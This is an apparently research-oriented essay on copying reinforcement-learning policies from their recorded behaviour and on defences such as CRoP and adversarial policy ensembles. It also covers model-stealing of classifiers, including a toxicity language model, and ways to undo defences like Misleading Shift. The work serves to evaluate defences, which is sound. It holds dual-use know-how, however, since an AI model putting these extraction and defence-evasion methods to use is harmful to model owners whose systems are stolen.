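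Because this method compares whole rules, the copier doesn't have to see any state twice. For example, a policy might push right whenever a pole leans past a certain angle. The recording contains 1,000 evenly spaced angles, each seen once, with δ = 0.7. The copier tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded actions. Each time the threshold moves one example further from the true angle, the number of disagreements rises by one with probability 0.7 and falls by one with probability 0.3. Thresholds far from the true angle therefore fit clearly worse, and the best fit is typically within about five examples of it. The copy is then wrong in at most about 0.5% of states, whereas a vote within any single state would be wrong 30% of the time.

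*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares the two approaches for labels from unreliable human workers. One collects enough votes on each example to be nearly certain of its label, and the other learns directly from the pooled noisy labels. Voting needs slightly more labels in total. A copier whose network generalises well can therefore skip the vote, and if rare states resemble common ones, it largely avoids the long wait for them.

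Noise could still make the computation harder. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-complete, even for very simple rules such as "answer yes if these features are all present", so no known method solves every case efficiently. But learning from noisy labels doesn't always require finding that rule. Angluin and Laird also gave an efficient way to learn a broader family of rules without finding the best fit.

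The copier doesn't need to know δ in advance either. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of η. Suppose every state has a candidate and δ is above one half. If the best-fitting policy disagrees with 30% of a long recording, δ is probably about 0.7.

### When the preferred action is in the minority

At δ = 0.5, a recording contains no information about which of two actions the policy prefers. Below 0.5, a majority vote picks the candidate, and more data only makes the wrong answer more certain. A target that prefers right with δ = 0.3 produces the same recordings as one that prefers left with δ = 0.7, so the recording alone can't distinguish the two.

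This matters for CRoP because its experiments often use low values of δ. Piazza and Behzadan's table of test runs lists fifteen distinct combinations of game, variant and settings, and δ is above one half in only three.

The preferred action remains the most common as long as δ is above 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of candidates, so δ can be lower when there are more candidates. With three candidates and δ = 0.4, each candidate has a probability of 0.2, and about 205 observations are enough for a 95% chance of a correct vote.

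An owner could confuse the copier more by using a different δ in each state. An example from Angluin and Laird applies directly here. A learner sees one input 10% of the time, with 60% of its labels flipped, and another 90% of the time, with 48% flipped. Fewer than half of all the labels are wrong, but the rule that best fits them is wrong on the first input. A copier who knew only the overall share of flipped labels would have no reason to suspect that input, and reversing every answer would correct the first input but make the copy wrong on the second.

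A copier that makes this mistake always plays the candidate action, and it loses less than ρ each time because CRoP allows only candidates below that limit. If playing the candidate loses ℓ, the copier loses ℓ per visit and the owner loses (1 − δ)ℓ on average. At δ = 0.3, the copier's loss is about 1.4 times the owner's. The ratio stays below two because the vote goes wrong in this way only when δ is below one half.

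A copier with a replica of the environment can also build two copies, one that takes the majority action and one that takes the minority action, and see which earns more. If each state had its own δ, there would be too many combinations to test this way. The recorded rewards would then be more useful, since they could show which action is better in each state.

### The copy's eventual loss

Whatever δ is, the copier can stop looking for the preferred action and simply imitate the randomised behaviour. Write π for the original policy, f for the defended one and C for the copy. The copy's shortfall from the original policy then has two parts:

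$$J_\pi - J_C = (J_\pi - J_f) + (J_f - J_C).$$

The first part is the return the owner gave up to randomise. The second is the copying error. If the copier's network can represent f and the copy runs in the same environment, this error approaches zero as the recording grows, so in the long run a copier who imitates f loses no more than the owner does. Piazza and Behzadan don't draw this conclusion, although it follows from their bound on the owner's loss.

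Over 500 steps with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, for example, the owner loses at most 35 points. A copy that always plays the majority action could lose up to 50, but one that reproduces the action frequencies eventually loses at most 35 too. At δ = 0.7, the owner loses up to 15 points, and a majority vote eventually recovers the original policy, which loses nothing.

The owner can thus end up with a worse policy than the copier. In the two-state task, for instance, the policy that stays in A one time in ten earns slightly less than a copy that always takes the policy's most common action in A.

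This limit exists because the same actions earn the owner's return and train the copier. It doesn't apply if the owner can give a copier different answers from those it uses in normal operation. Zhuang and colleagues' countermeasure does this by answering at random only when a query lies outside the normal range of inputs. An owner whose policy acts in public can't do this, because everyone sees the same actions.

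The limit concerns what happens eventually, so it leaves room for delay. It also applies only to return, not to fidelity.

### Policies with a hidden memory

A policy could also randomise in ways that depend on something the copier can't see. For example, it might draw a secret number at the start of each episode and let that number influence every later action. The policy would then take different actions in the same state in different episodes, and a clone that sees only the current state would mix them together. It might seem that such a clone could do much worse than the owner.

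For ordinary returns it doesn't, because of a theorem from the 1960s. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, considered a system with finitely many states and actions, controlled by a rule that may use the whole history. They showed that some rule using only the current state and the time produces the same probability of every state-action pair at every step. The matching rule plays each action with the probability

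$$g_t(a|s) = P_f(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

This is the fraction of visits to state s at step t in which the original policy f plays action a. Given enough data, a behavioural clone that takes t as an input learns exactly this fraction.

The proof is by induction on the time step. Both policies start from the same distribution of states. Suppose their state distributions match at step t. In each state, the clone chooses actions with the same probabilities as the original policy, so the distributions of state-action pairs match as well. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state distributions also match at step t + 1. The same argument applies to every later step.

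The expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by the probability of that pair at each step, so it must be the same for the clone as for the original policy. Mansour notes in *The Return Function* that this holds for fixed-length, average and discounted returns. The earlier limit on the clone's eventual loss therefore also applies to policies with a hidden memory.

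In a small example of this averaging, an agent starts in state u or v with equal probability and has to reach a goal. Policy 1 goes from u to v and from v to the goal. Policy 2 goes from v to u and from u to the goal. The owner secretly picks one of the two with equal probability at the start of each episode. Whichever policy the owner picks, half of the episodes take one step and half take two, so the average is 1.5 steps.

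The agent moves from u to v in a quarter of all episodes and from u to the goal in half of all episodes. A clone that ignores the time therefore moves from u to v with probability 1/3 and from u to the goal with probability 2/3. Likewise, it moves from v to u with probability 1/3 and from v to the goal with probability 2/3. Each step reaches the goal with probability 2/3, so the clone, like the agent, takes 1.5 steps on average.

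The clone doesn't behave like the owner in every respect. It sometimes moves from u to v and back, which neither of the owner's policies does, and one in nine of its episodes lasts longer than two steps. It offsets these longer episodes by finishing in one step in two-thirds of its episodes, compared with half for the owner.

If episodes end after two steps whether or not the agent has reached the goal, the clone fails in one episode in nine, while the owner never fails. To prevent these failures, the copier needs to include the time step among the clone's inputs. The clone then goes straight to the goal half the time at the first step and always at the second, because the owner did so in every recorded episode that reached a second step.

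For discounted returns over an unlimited time, a clone that does not track time can match the owner's expected return. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* show that dividing the discounted visits to a state-action pair by all discounted visits to its state gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure as the original. To use this result, the copier has to count an observation at step t with weight $\gamma^t$. With γ = 0.9, the owner in the example takes 1.45 discounted steps on average. A clone trained on unweighted counts goes to the other state with probability 1/3 and takes 1.43, while one trained on weighted counts goes there with probability 0.345 and takes exactly 1.45.

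The result also depends on where episodes start. If every recorded episode starts in u, the agent reaches v only under Policy 1 and always goes straight on to the goal. The clone learns to do the same. If the clone is then started in v, it takes one step, while the owner takes 1.5 on average. Here the change of starting state helps the copier, but a clone that starts in a state missing from the recording could do far worse than the owner.

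*On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) extended the theorem to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and motor forces. It also identified cases where the theorem fails because the expected number of visits is infinite. An earlier paper, *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), gives ensembles of policies as one reason for studying the question.

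#### Scores that don't add up step by step

The theorem assumes that the return is a sum of rewards for individual steps. Suppose a patrol robot leaves its base twice per episode. It picks one of two rooms at random for the first trip and visits the other on the second. A memoryless clone picks a room at random on each trip, even if it knows which trip it is on. Both robots visit each room once per episode on average, so they earn the same if each visit earns a point. If a robot earns a point only for visiting both rooms, the original always earns it and the clone earns it half the time.

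*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) studies a task of this kind, in which an agent should visit states as evenly as possible within a single trial. Policies that use their history can achieve the best result, while memoryless policies generally can't.

A copier can respond by giving the clone a memory. In the patrol example, the clone only has to remember which room it visited first. Strauch and Veinott (1966) showed in *A property of sequential control processes* that whenever a policy is drawn at random at the start, some single rule based on the visible history gives every possible episode the same probability as the secret draw. They concluded that "nothing new is introduced by initial randomization". A recurrent network trained on whole episodes could in principle learn such a rule, though it might need many more episodes than a memoryless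 clone needs to match an ordinary return.

### Evidence from classifiers

Researchers have studied noisy answers more thoroughly for classifiers than for policies. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) copied models that classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social platform, using only the predicted class of each node queried. On one dataset, the copy reached 91% accuracy after 100 queries, whereas an earlier method had needed about 5,000 queries and more detailed answers.

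The copier saves queries by building most of its network without querying the target. It first obtains an *encoder*, the part of the network that turns each node into a list of informative numbers. For some tasks, an encoder with random parameters is good enough. The copier then groups similar nodes, queries the target about one node from each group, and uses the answers to train only the small final part of the network.

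Podhajski and colleagues report that the attack remains effective with a defence against extraction in place. Label-noise theory suggests that flipping a few answers would do little to stop it. If the owner flipped 10% of answers at random, the copier would need about 1.6 times as many queries (1/0.8²) under the two-label formula, or roughly 160 instead of 100. A copier of a policy could similarly reduce the observations it needs by learning to interpret states from its own practice in the environment, and the noise would then multiply that smaller number.

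Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) developed Model Privacy, a general theory of such defences. They measure *utility loss*, the average error that a defence adds to the answers ordinary users receive, and *privacy level*, the error of the best copy that the attacker can make from n queries. They can then compare the privacy levels of defences with the same utility loss.

One of their theorems covers a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n both without a defence and when the owner flips each answer independently with a fixed probability below one half. This agrees with Angluin and Laird, because a factor such as 1/(1 − 2η)² raises the error at every n without changing how fast it falls.

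Independent noise is more effective when the answers are numbers. For functions of one variable with a limited slope, the squared error after $n$ queries falls as $1/n^2$ without noise and as $1/n^{2/3}$ with noise of a fixed size. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10 queries without noise and 1,000 with it. Randomising the force of a motor could therefore delay a copier more than randomising a choice between left and right, at least when the copier knows little about the form of the policy.

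#### Noise that doesn't average out

Wang and colleagues also analyse noise that is correlated over long stretches, so that answers that are too high tend to occur together. Averaging removes this noise slowly. If the correlation between two answers k queries apart falls as $k^{-0.2}$, about a quarter of the noise's variance remains in the copy's error after 1,000 queries.

CRoP could use the same idea by deciding once per episode, for each state, whether to play the preferred action or a candidate, instead of drawing at every visit. All the votes for a state from one episode would then agree. In the 20-state task at δ = 0.7, a copier who relies on the bound needs 38 votes per state, which takes two episodes with fresh draws but 38 with one draw per episode. The owner's average loss would be about the same if playing the candidate didn't bring the policy back to the same state more often.

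This delays a copier better than CRoP's own rule does, but a copier who pools data across states would suffer less, because every state has its own draw. The occupancy theorem still limits the eventual loss, since the draw is a form of hidden memory. If the owner kept the same draw for a month, anyone who watched for a few hours would see a deterministic policy and could copy it from one observation per state. That copy would earn, on average, what the owner earned during the month.

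Wang and colleagues call the extreme case constant noising, in which every answer shifts by the same amount. The attacker learns the shifted model, so its error stays at least on the order of the utility loss, however many queries it makes. For a policy, the equivalent is to deploy a slightly worse version permanently and let the attacker copy it. Wang and colleagues also show that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor against an attacker who averages the nearest recorded answers. This result for classifiers and regression models parallels the limit on a copied policy's loss.

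Some of their defences do exceed it, but only by exploiting a particular learning method. *Order Disguise* works against an attacker who fits a polynomial and chooses its degree automatically. The owner alters the answers so that a polynomial of too high a degree fits them best but predicts badly elsewhere. In a simulation with a quadratic target, it was the only one of five defences that harmed the attacker more than it harmed ordinary users.

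Order Disguise requires all the queries before it answers any of them. A policy has to choose each action before the later states are known, and those states depend partly on its actions. Wang and colleagues leave open how to defend against queries that arrive one at a time. An attacker who suspected Order Disguise was in use could also switch to averaging the nearest answers, which brings the error back to the order of the utility loss.

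The largest experiment used a language model that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Its owner had trained it on about 160,000 comments, but an attacker could build a copy with 85% accuracy from 1,000 queries if the model had no defence. Shuffling the class probabilities in a random selection of answers barely hindered the attacker. A defence called *Misleading Shift*, which moves every answer towards the class most common among the queries, worked much better. The copies gave nearly every comment the same label, and their F1 score, which measures how well they find toxic comments, was close to zero.

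The attacker in this experiment trained on the answers without adjusting them. Misleading Shift adds a constant to the log-probability of one class, which multiplies the odds of that class by the same factor in every answer. The comments therefore keep their order from least to most toxic. An attacker with a few dozen hand-labelled comments could find the threshold that best separates the toxic ones from the rest and use it instead of 50%, which might undo much of the damage.

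## How copiers learn from noisy behaviour

People make mistakes when they demonstrate a task, so robotics researchers have developed many ways to learn from imperfect recordings. A copier could use the same methods on a policy that deliberately acts at random.

### Filtering out the random actions

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, repeat behavioural cloning on the same recording. They train the first clone in the ordinary way. For each later clone, they weight every recorded action by the probability that the previous clone gave it, so less probable actions count for less.

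Suppose action a makes up a fraction $p_a$ of the recorded actions in some state. A clone that fits the recording perfectly plays a with probability $p_a$ after one round. In the second round, each of those examples has weight $p_a$, so the new probability is proportional to $p_a^2$. After M rounds it is

$$\frac{p_a^M}{\sum_b p_b^M}.$$

Under CRoP with one candidate and δ = 0.7, five rounds raise the probability of the preferred action from 70% to 98.6%. The method approaches a majority vote, except that a neural network can also pool evidence from similar states. Like a vote, it fails when the preferred action is in the minority. At δ = 0.3, five rounds lower that action's probability from 30% to 1.4%.

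Sasaki and Yamashina tested the method on four simulated robots. At each step, the target took a non-optimal action with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.5, and the recording contained the action it actually took. An observer of CRoP sees similar data, although CRoP only allows near-best actions.

Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the original policy without noise. In one comparison with 50,000 recorded steps, a single ordinary clone averaged 0.20, an ensemble of five ordinary clones 0.44 and the paper's method 0.75. Its copies matched the original in Ant and HalfCheetah but reached only 0.57 in Hopper and 0.36 in Walker2d. When 30% of actions were random, longer recordings brought its copies up to the original's performance, while ordinary clones gained little from the extra data. The method also beat ordinary cloning in CartPole. It needs no access to the environment, but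 five rounds with five networks take 25 times as much computation as training one clone.

The copies were worse when the non-optimal action was always the same one (zero on every control) than when the noise was spread out. The fixed-action result is more relevant to CRoP in a two-action task, where all the randomness in a state falls on a single candidate action.

Sasaki and Yamashina left state-dependent noise for later work. CRoP's noise is of this kind, because some states have no candidates. Yu, Han and Tsang (2024), in *USN*, studied both state-dependent and state-independent noise in tasks with discrete actions. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a recorded action that a partly trained network still fits badly is probably wrong. USN trains the network away from such actions and uses the network's uncertainty to decide how many to treat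 this way. It significantly improved the final reward in up to 94% of comparisons. However, the noise affected only the recorded labels, as if careless annotators had labelled video of an expert. A CRoP policy carries out its random actions, so they also change which states the copier sees.

Newer methods have the same aim. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) changes the cloning loss so that a robot learns what a person meant to do rather than what they did. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) repairs the recorded demonstrations and uses Sasaki and Yamashina's method as a baseline.

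### Comparing recordings with different amounts of noise

A copier with several recordings may find the preferred action even when it is in the minority. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning from several demonstrators whose skill levels differ and are unknown. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. Pairs that come mostly from the better demonstrators are probably good, so the method converts the classifier's predictions into a score for each pair. It alternates between estimating the scores and the skill levels, then trains a policy in the environment with the scores as rewards.

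A CRoP owner who varies δ over time to confuse copiers could help them instead. Suppose the owner sets δ to 0.3 one week and 0.45 the next. In a state with one candidate, the preferred action's share rises from 30% to 45%. A majority vote picks the wrong action in both weeks, but a copier who knows which week had the higher δ can identify the preferred action from the rise. About 80 observations of the state in each week would make the rise twice its standard error. Higher recorded rewards could show which week had the higher δ. Pan and colleagues face the same ambiguity and need as little as one query to an expert to resolve it.

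In simulated control tasks, Pan and colleagues' method did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal part of the data, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal. The result might not carry over to CRoP. The method models each recording as a mixture of data from a good policy and a bad one, each visiting its own states. But a CRoP policy switches between preferred and candidate actions within an episode, so its random actions affect the states in which it takes its preferred actions.

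### Doing better than the target

Filtering can at best recover the original policy. A copier with a simulator could instead work out what the target was trying to achieve and then do it better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward function from episodes ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each state. If the rewards add up to $R_i$ in episode i and $R_j$ in episode j, the network's predicted probability that j is the better episode is

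$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the ranking. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward.

T-REX, trained on 12 ranked episodes per game, beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but it scored zero in Hero. In the simulated robot task Hopper, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise rankings.

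T-REX needs episodes of clearly different quality, which a CRoP policy doesn't provide. In a 500-step task where every step has a candidate action that loses 0.1 points, the number of random actions at δ = 0.7 varies by about 10 from episode to episode, which changes the return by only about one point. Ranking the episodes by return would therefore mostly reflect randomness in the environment.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need to supply a ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the target and adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone. It ranks the episodes by noise level, assuming that noisier ones are worse, and applies T-REX to this ranking. Its policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although these scores are for the best of three training runs.

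The demonstrations for both methods came mostly from partly trained agents, which had a lot of room to improve, whereas a policy defended by CRoP should already be close to its best. D-REX's theorem guarantees an improvement only if the target's shortfall from the optimum is more than $2e/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term for imperfect training, where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. If the original policy was optimal, CRoP's discounted loss is at most $(1-\delta)\rho/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee therefore requires e to be below $(1-\delta)\rho/2$, or 0.015 points when δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1. A copy might still beat the defended policy without the guarantee, but only by a little.

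T-REX and D-REX also need a lot of practice, 50 million frames per Atari game. A copier who can see the real rewards could use those frames for ordinary training, so these methods make the most sense for someone who has a simulator but can't see the rewards.

### Improving a rough copy

A copier with access to both rewards and an environment can use a noisy clone as a starting point. For example, *Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (2021) combines an imitation loss with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, to learn a better policy than poor demonstrations alone allow.

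How well this works depends on how long the copier keeps imitating. In their T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues note that agents trained this way often struggle to do much better than their demonstrator. They criticise the margin loss used in DQfD, which keeps training the agent to value the demonstrator's actions above the alternatives. Piazza and Behzadan's copier used DQfD, so in states where the candidate was more common, the margin loss would have kept counteracting what the copy learned from its own practice. A copier could avoid this by reducing the weight of the loss over time.

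With practice, a copier can rule out actions that lose a lot of return much faster than actions that lose only a little. Suppose it compares two actions by trying each n times, and the return from a single trial has a standard deviation of 1. For a difference of ρ in average return to be twice its standard error, n has to be about 8/ρ². A difference of 1 therefore takes 8 trials per action, and a difference of 0.1 takes 800. CRoP with a small ρ leaves the copy with habits that take many trials to correct but reduce its return very little.

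### When noise makes copying easier

The target's randomness can also help the copier, because a target that sometimes acts at random visits more states, and the recording includes its recoveries from them.

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) deliberately adds noise to a supervisor's actions during a demonstration, and the supervisor has to correct the result. It sets the size and direction of the noise to resemble the current copy's errors, so the demonstrations concentrate on the mistakes the copy is likely to make.

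In one experiment, four people taught a robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects. After 40 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with ordinary cloning. Doubling the noise setting reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the people found the extra noise harder to work with. On a simulated humanoid, DART matched DAgger, and the supervisor's reward fell by only about 5% during data collection.

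The accompanying theory is weaker than these results. It gives an upper bound on the mismatch between the recorded states and the states the copy visits. This bound is infinite for a deterministic target and finite for one with Gaussian noise, but a finite bound can still be too large to be useful. Laskey and colleagues also point out that noise does not help if the copier has enough data and can represent the target perfectly.

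Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a stronger guarantee for continuous control, where a copy's errors can otherwise grow exponentially. If half of the recorded episodes include random disturbances of size σ, and the target and the physical system are smooth enough, the copy's total squared error over T steps is at most of order T/σ² times its error on the recording. In the simulated task HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger without needing to observe the copy's behaviour.

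The undisturbed half of the recording also matters, because it shows what the target does when left alone. Suppose a target returns to the centre of its path in a single step and would then stay there. If something knocks it away at every step, the recording may almost never show what it does at the centre. CRoP has a similar effect, because a long episode contains hardly any stretches without random actions. If a copier removes the randomness, the resulting policy may visit states that the recording barely covers. Copying the randomness as well avoids this problem, but the copy then loses return just as the owner's policy does.

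Zhang and colleagues also analyse *action chunking*, in which the copy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. Without chunking, a small error changes the state, and the copy may react badly to the new state and increase the error. If the system settles by itself, a few steps without reacting give the error time to fade. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. In HalfCheetah, which doesn't settle by itself, chunking severely reduced performance.

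A randomising target interferes with chunking. At δ = 0.7, if every state has a candidate, only about 6% of eight-action sequences contain no random action. The later actions in a sequence also depend on the states that earlier random actions led to, and the copy has no access to those states when it selects the chunk.

### Intended and executed actions

DART and the method of Zhang and colleagues both disturb the action the target executes but record the action it originally chose. The copier therefore gets unusual states with the correct response to each. Someone watching a CRoP policy also gets unusual states, but sees only the executed action and can't tell whether it was the one the policy originally chose.

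Zhang and colleagues tested recordings that contained the disturbed actions instead. In HalfCheetah, the largest noise they tried changed each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the copies failed badly. Noise that is zero on average eventually cancels out, but reducing an error of 0.4 to 0.01 takes about 1,600 comparable observations. At the recording lengths they tested, seeing more states didn't make up for the noise in the actions.

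With discrete actions, randomisation can help the copier more than it hinders it. In the two-state task, a recording of the best policy starting from B contains no visits to A. With ρ = 2 and δ = 0.9, CRoP tries to leave B one time in ten, and 100 recorded steps include about seven visits to A. Three visits are enough for a 95% chance of identifying the preferred action there. The owner's expected return from B falls from 10 to 8.4, and the copier learns how to get back to the food. With ρ = 1, CRoP doesn't randomise in B, and the copier learns nothing about A.

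The extra states should matter most when recordings are short, the undefended target rarely strays from its routine, and the preferred action is still clearly the most common. Hiding the preferred action should matter more when ordinary play already covers the states a copy will meet, or when δ is close to the point where a vote fails. CRoP chooses among discrete actions, for which errors tend to build up less severely than in continuous control, so hiding the preferred action will probably outweigh the effect of the extra states in most of its uses. This prediction comes from theory and related experiments, because the CRoP experiments didn't separate the two effects.

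A copier who can query the target could collect data much like a DART recording, which pairs unusual states with intended actions. At δ = 0.7, the copier can identify the intended action with about 95% probability by querying the same recorded state 15 times, if there is one candidate and the owner makes a fresh draw each time.

### How to test a defence fairly

A researcher who controls the target can record the intended action as well as the executed one, and can therefore measure the two effects separately. Four kinds of recording are enough:

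| Recording | Policy that chose the states | Action recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended play | Original | Preferred |
| Noisy labels | Original | A random draw that nobody executed |
| Recovery data | Defended | Preferred |
| Observer's view | Defended | Executed |

The difference between copies trained on undefended play and copies trained on recovery data shows how much the extra states help. The difference between copies trained on recovery data and copies trained on the observer's view shows how much worse a copy gets when the copier doesn't know the intended action. Copies trained on noisy labels show how much of that harm would occur even if the states stayed the same.

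The copiers need to know how the defence works, including δ and ρ, because this knowledge can completely change the result. For example, in a state with one candidate and δ = 0.3, a copier who knows the setting picks the less common action. The test should include at least a copier who filters out random actions, one who imitates the defended policy's action frequencies, and, where rewards and an environment are available, one who continues training with reinforcement learning. Researchers should tune each copier on defended recordings of other targets. Otherwise, a copy may be poor only because the copier's settings were chosen for clean data.

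For copiers who practise in the environment, the baseline is again an agent with the same amount of practice but no recording. It also helps to copy an undefended policy with the same return as the defended one, such as a version saved earlier in training, because a copy of the defended policy might be worse only because that policy has a lower return than the original.

The main result should be a graph of the copy's return against the number of recorded steps, from a single episode up to the point where more data no longer helps. Zhang and colleagues plot their results this way, with five copies for each setting and 100 test episodes, and show the spread as well as the median. A defence that only delays copying moves the curve to the right without changing the height it reaches, while one that makes the copy permanently worse causes the curve to level off lower down. If the copier wants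 fidelity, a second graph should show the distance between the copy's action probabilities and the target's.

The researcher can check these curves against theory. In a two-action task where every state has a candidate, label noise alone should make the copier need about 6 times as many recorded steps at δ = 0.7. A smaller increase would suggest that the extra states help the copier. If even the best copy levels off below the defended policy's performance, the copiers in the test are probably too weak, because a copier that imitates the defended policy's action frequencies should eventually perform as well as that policy.

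## Ensembles that hide which policy is acting

The CRoP defence of Piazza and Behzadan makes a new random choice at every step, whereas Zhan and colleagues randomise once per episode. In Zhan and colleagues' method, which they call an adversarial policy ensemble, the owner trains several policies, secretly draws one at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Each policy does the task reasonably well, but the owner trains them so that someone who fits a clone to the mixed recordings gets a bad policy. They claim in their abstract that the demonstrations are "guaranteed to be useless" to an observer.

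### What the clone averages

Suppose a robot starts in a random cell of a corridor with 19 cells and an exit at each end. One policy always walks right and the other always walks left. The owner tosses a coin to choose between them, and an episode takes 10 steps on average. (Walking to the nearer exit would take about 5.3.)

An ordinary clone sees only the current cell, so it learns a blend of the two policies. If $\pi_i$ is policy i, a clone with enough data learns

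$$C(a|s) = \sum_i P(i|s)\,\pi_i(a|s),$$

where P(i|s) is the share of the recorded visits to state s that policy i made. These shares differ from state to state. A robot walking right passes through the fifth cell from the left only if it started in cells 1 to 5, while a robot walking left passes through it from any of cells 5 to 19. The first policy therefore makes 5 of every 20 visits, and the clone turns right there a quarter of the time.

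The clone that uses the shares tends to drift towards the nearer exit and takes 10 steps on average, the same as the owner. A copy that gave the two policies equal weight in every cell would wander at random and take 70 steps on average.

### Training against an imagined copy

Zhan and colleagues state the owner's problem as a constrained optimisation. The owner wants to make the clone's expected return $J_C$ as low as possible while every policy in the ensemble keeps a return of at least some level α. For training, they replace the constraint with a weight β. Up to a constant factor, the owner of n policies then maximises

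$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_{\pi_i} - \beta J_C.$$

A larger β puts more emphasis on harming the clone.

They optimise this with a modified *policy gradient*. A standard policy gradient method runs the policy, then raises the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers the probability of the others. For a single policy, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla \ln \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

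where $G_t$ is the return from step t onwards.

The modified method needs two kinds of episode. In the first, the ensemble's members act and learn to do the task better. In the second, the imagined copy C acts, and the owner makes the ensemble less likely to take the actions that worked well for C. The owner derives C from the ensemble's own policies, so this doesn't require a real copier.

An update to one policy affects the copy in two ways. If the visit shares stay fixed, changing $\pi_i(a|s)$ changes C(a|s) by P(i|s) times as much. In the fifth cell of the corridor, if the right-walking policy became 0.1 less likely to go right, the copy would become 0.025 less likely to do so. But the update also changes where that policy goes, which changes the shares. An algorithm that left out this second effect could overestimate the harm to the copy.

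### The grid experiment

Zhan and colleagues tested an ensemble of two policies on a 10×10 grid, where an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They cloned the ensemble from one million state-action pairs. For comparison, they cloned an ordinary ensemble of near-optimal policies, trained without the term that penalises the clone's success.

| Policy | Return | Steps compared with the optimum |
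| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal policy | −9 | 1.0 times |
| Ordinary ensemble | −16.74 | 1.9 times |
| Clone of the ordinary ensemble | −16.67 | 1.9 times |
| Adversarial ensemble | −16.24 | 1.8 times |
| Clone of the adversarial ensemble | −44.27 | 4.9 times |

The paper's headline figure is that the clone takes over 5 times as long as the optimal policy, though the returns in the table give a ratio slightly under 5. But the copier was watching the ensemble, and the clone takes about 2.7 times as long as the ensemble does.

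This protection also makes the owner's episodes about 80% longer than they would be under the optimal policy. In a task as small as this one, a copier with a replica of the environment could ignore the recording, train from scratch and end up with a better policy than the owner's.

Still, a factor of 2.7 would be a far larger effect than CRoP can guarantee. The ordinary ensemble is a useful control because it shows that cloning a mixture of two policies does not by itself make the copy worse, so the adversarial training caused whatever went wrong for the copier.

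### A conflict with the occupancy-measure theorem

The result is hard to reconcile with the theorem that a memoryless clone can match the expected return of any policy, including one with a hidden draw. If the theorem applies, $J_C$ equals the ensemble's average return, so the training objective becomes (1 − β) times that average and there is no trade-off. The best ensemble has only optimal policies when β is below 1, and only the worst possible policies when β is above 1. The constrained version has the same problem, because the return of a clone that matches the ensemble's average can't fall below α.

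The returns of the ordinary ensemble and its clone differ by only 0.07, as the theorem predicts, but those of the adversarial ensemble and its clone differ by 28. Too little data is unlikely to explain this gap, because a million pairs come to roughly 60,000 episodes, or an average of 10,000 visits per cell.

Zhan and colleagues cap the time to reach the goal at 100 steps, and a cap can break the theorem. To see how, let N(s) be the expected number of recorded steps in state s per episode, $p_0(s)$ the probability of starting there, and P(s|s′,a) the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. If every episode runs to the goal, each visit to s is either a start or an arrival from the previous step:

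$$N(s) = p_0(s) + \sum_{s',a} N(s')\,C(a|s')\,P(s|s',a).$$

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* proves the theorem by applying this flow equation repeatedly. The clone's visits, M(s), satisfy the same equation, so M and N are equal.

Now suppose the owner's episodes stop after 100 steps. Some of them arrive in s just as the recording ends, so the arrival doesn't become a recorded step. If that happens with probability k(s), the equation for the recording becomes

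$$N(s) = p_0(s) + \sum_{s',a} N(s')\,C(a|s')\,P(s|s',a) - k(s).$$

A clone that runs until it reaches the goal has no such missing term. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that its extra visits, M − N, are the ones it would make if it started in each state s with probability k(s). Write $T_C(s)$ for the clone's average time to the goal from s. Then

$$\text{clone's average time} = \text{owner's recorded average} + \sum_s k(s)\,T_C(s).$$

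The clone has to finish the episodes that the owner didn't.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* gives a counterexample that is in effect a two-policy ensemble of this kind. In a single state, one policy leaves at once and the other stays forever, and each acts in half the episodes. No memoryless policy can reproduce the ensemble's visits, because any chance of leaving means it leaves eventually. If recordings are cut at 100 steps, the owner's ensemble spends an average of 50.5 steps in the state. The recordings contain one departure for every 101 steps, so the clone takes 101 steps on average to leave.

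#### Could the cut-off explain the whole gap?

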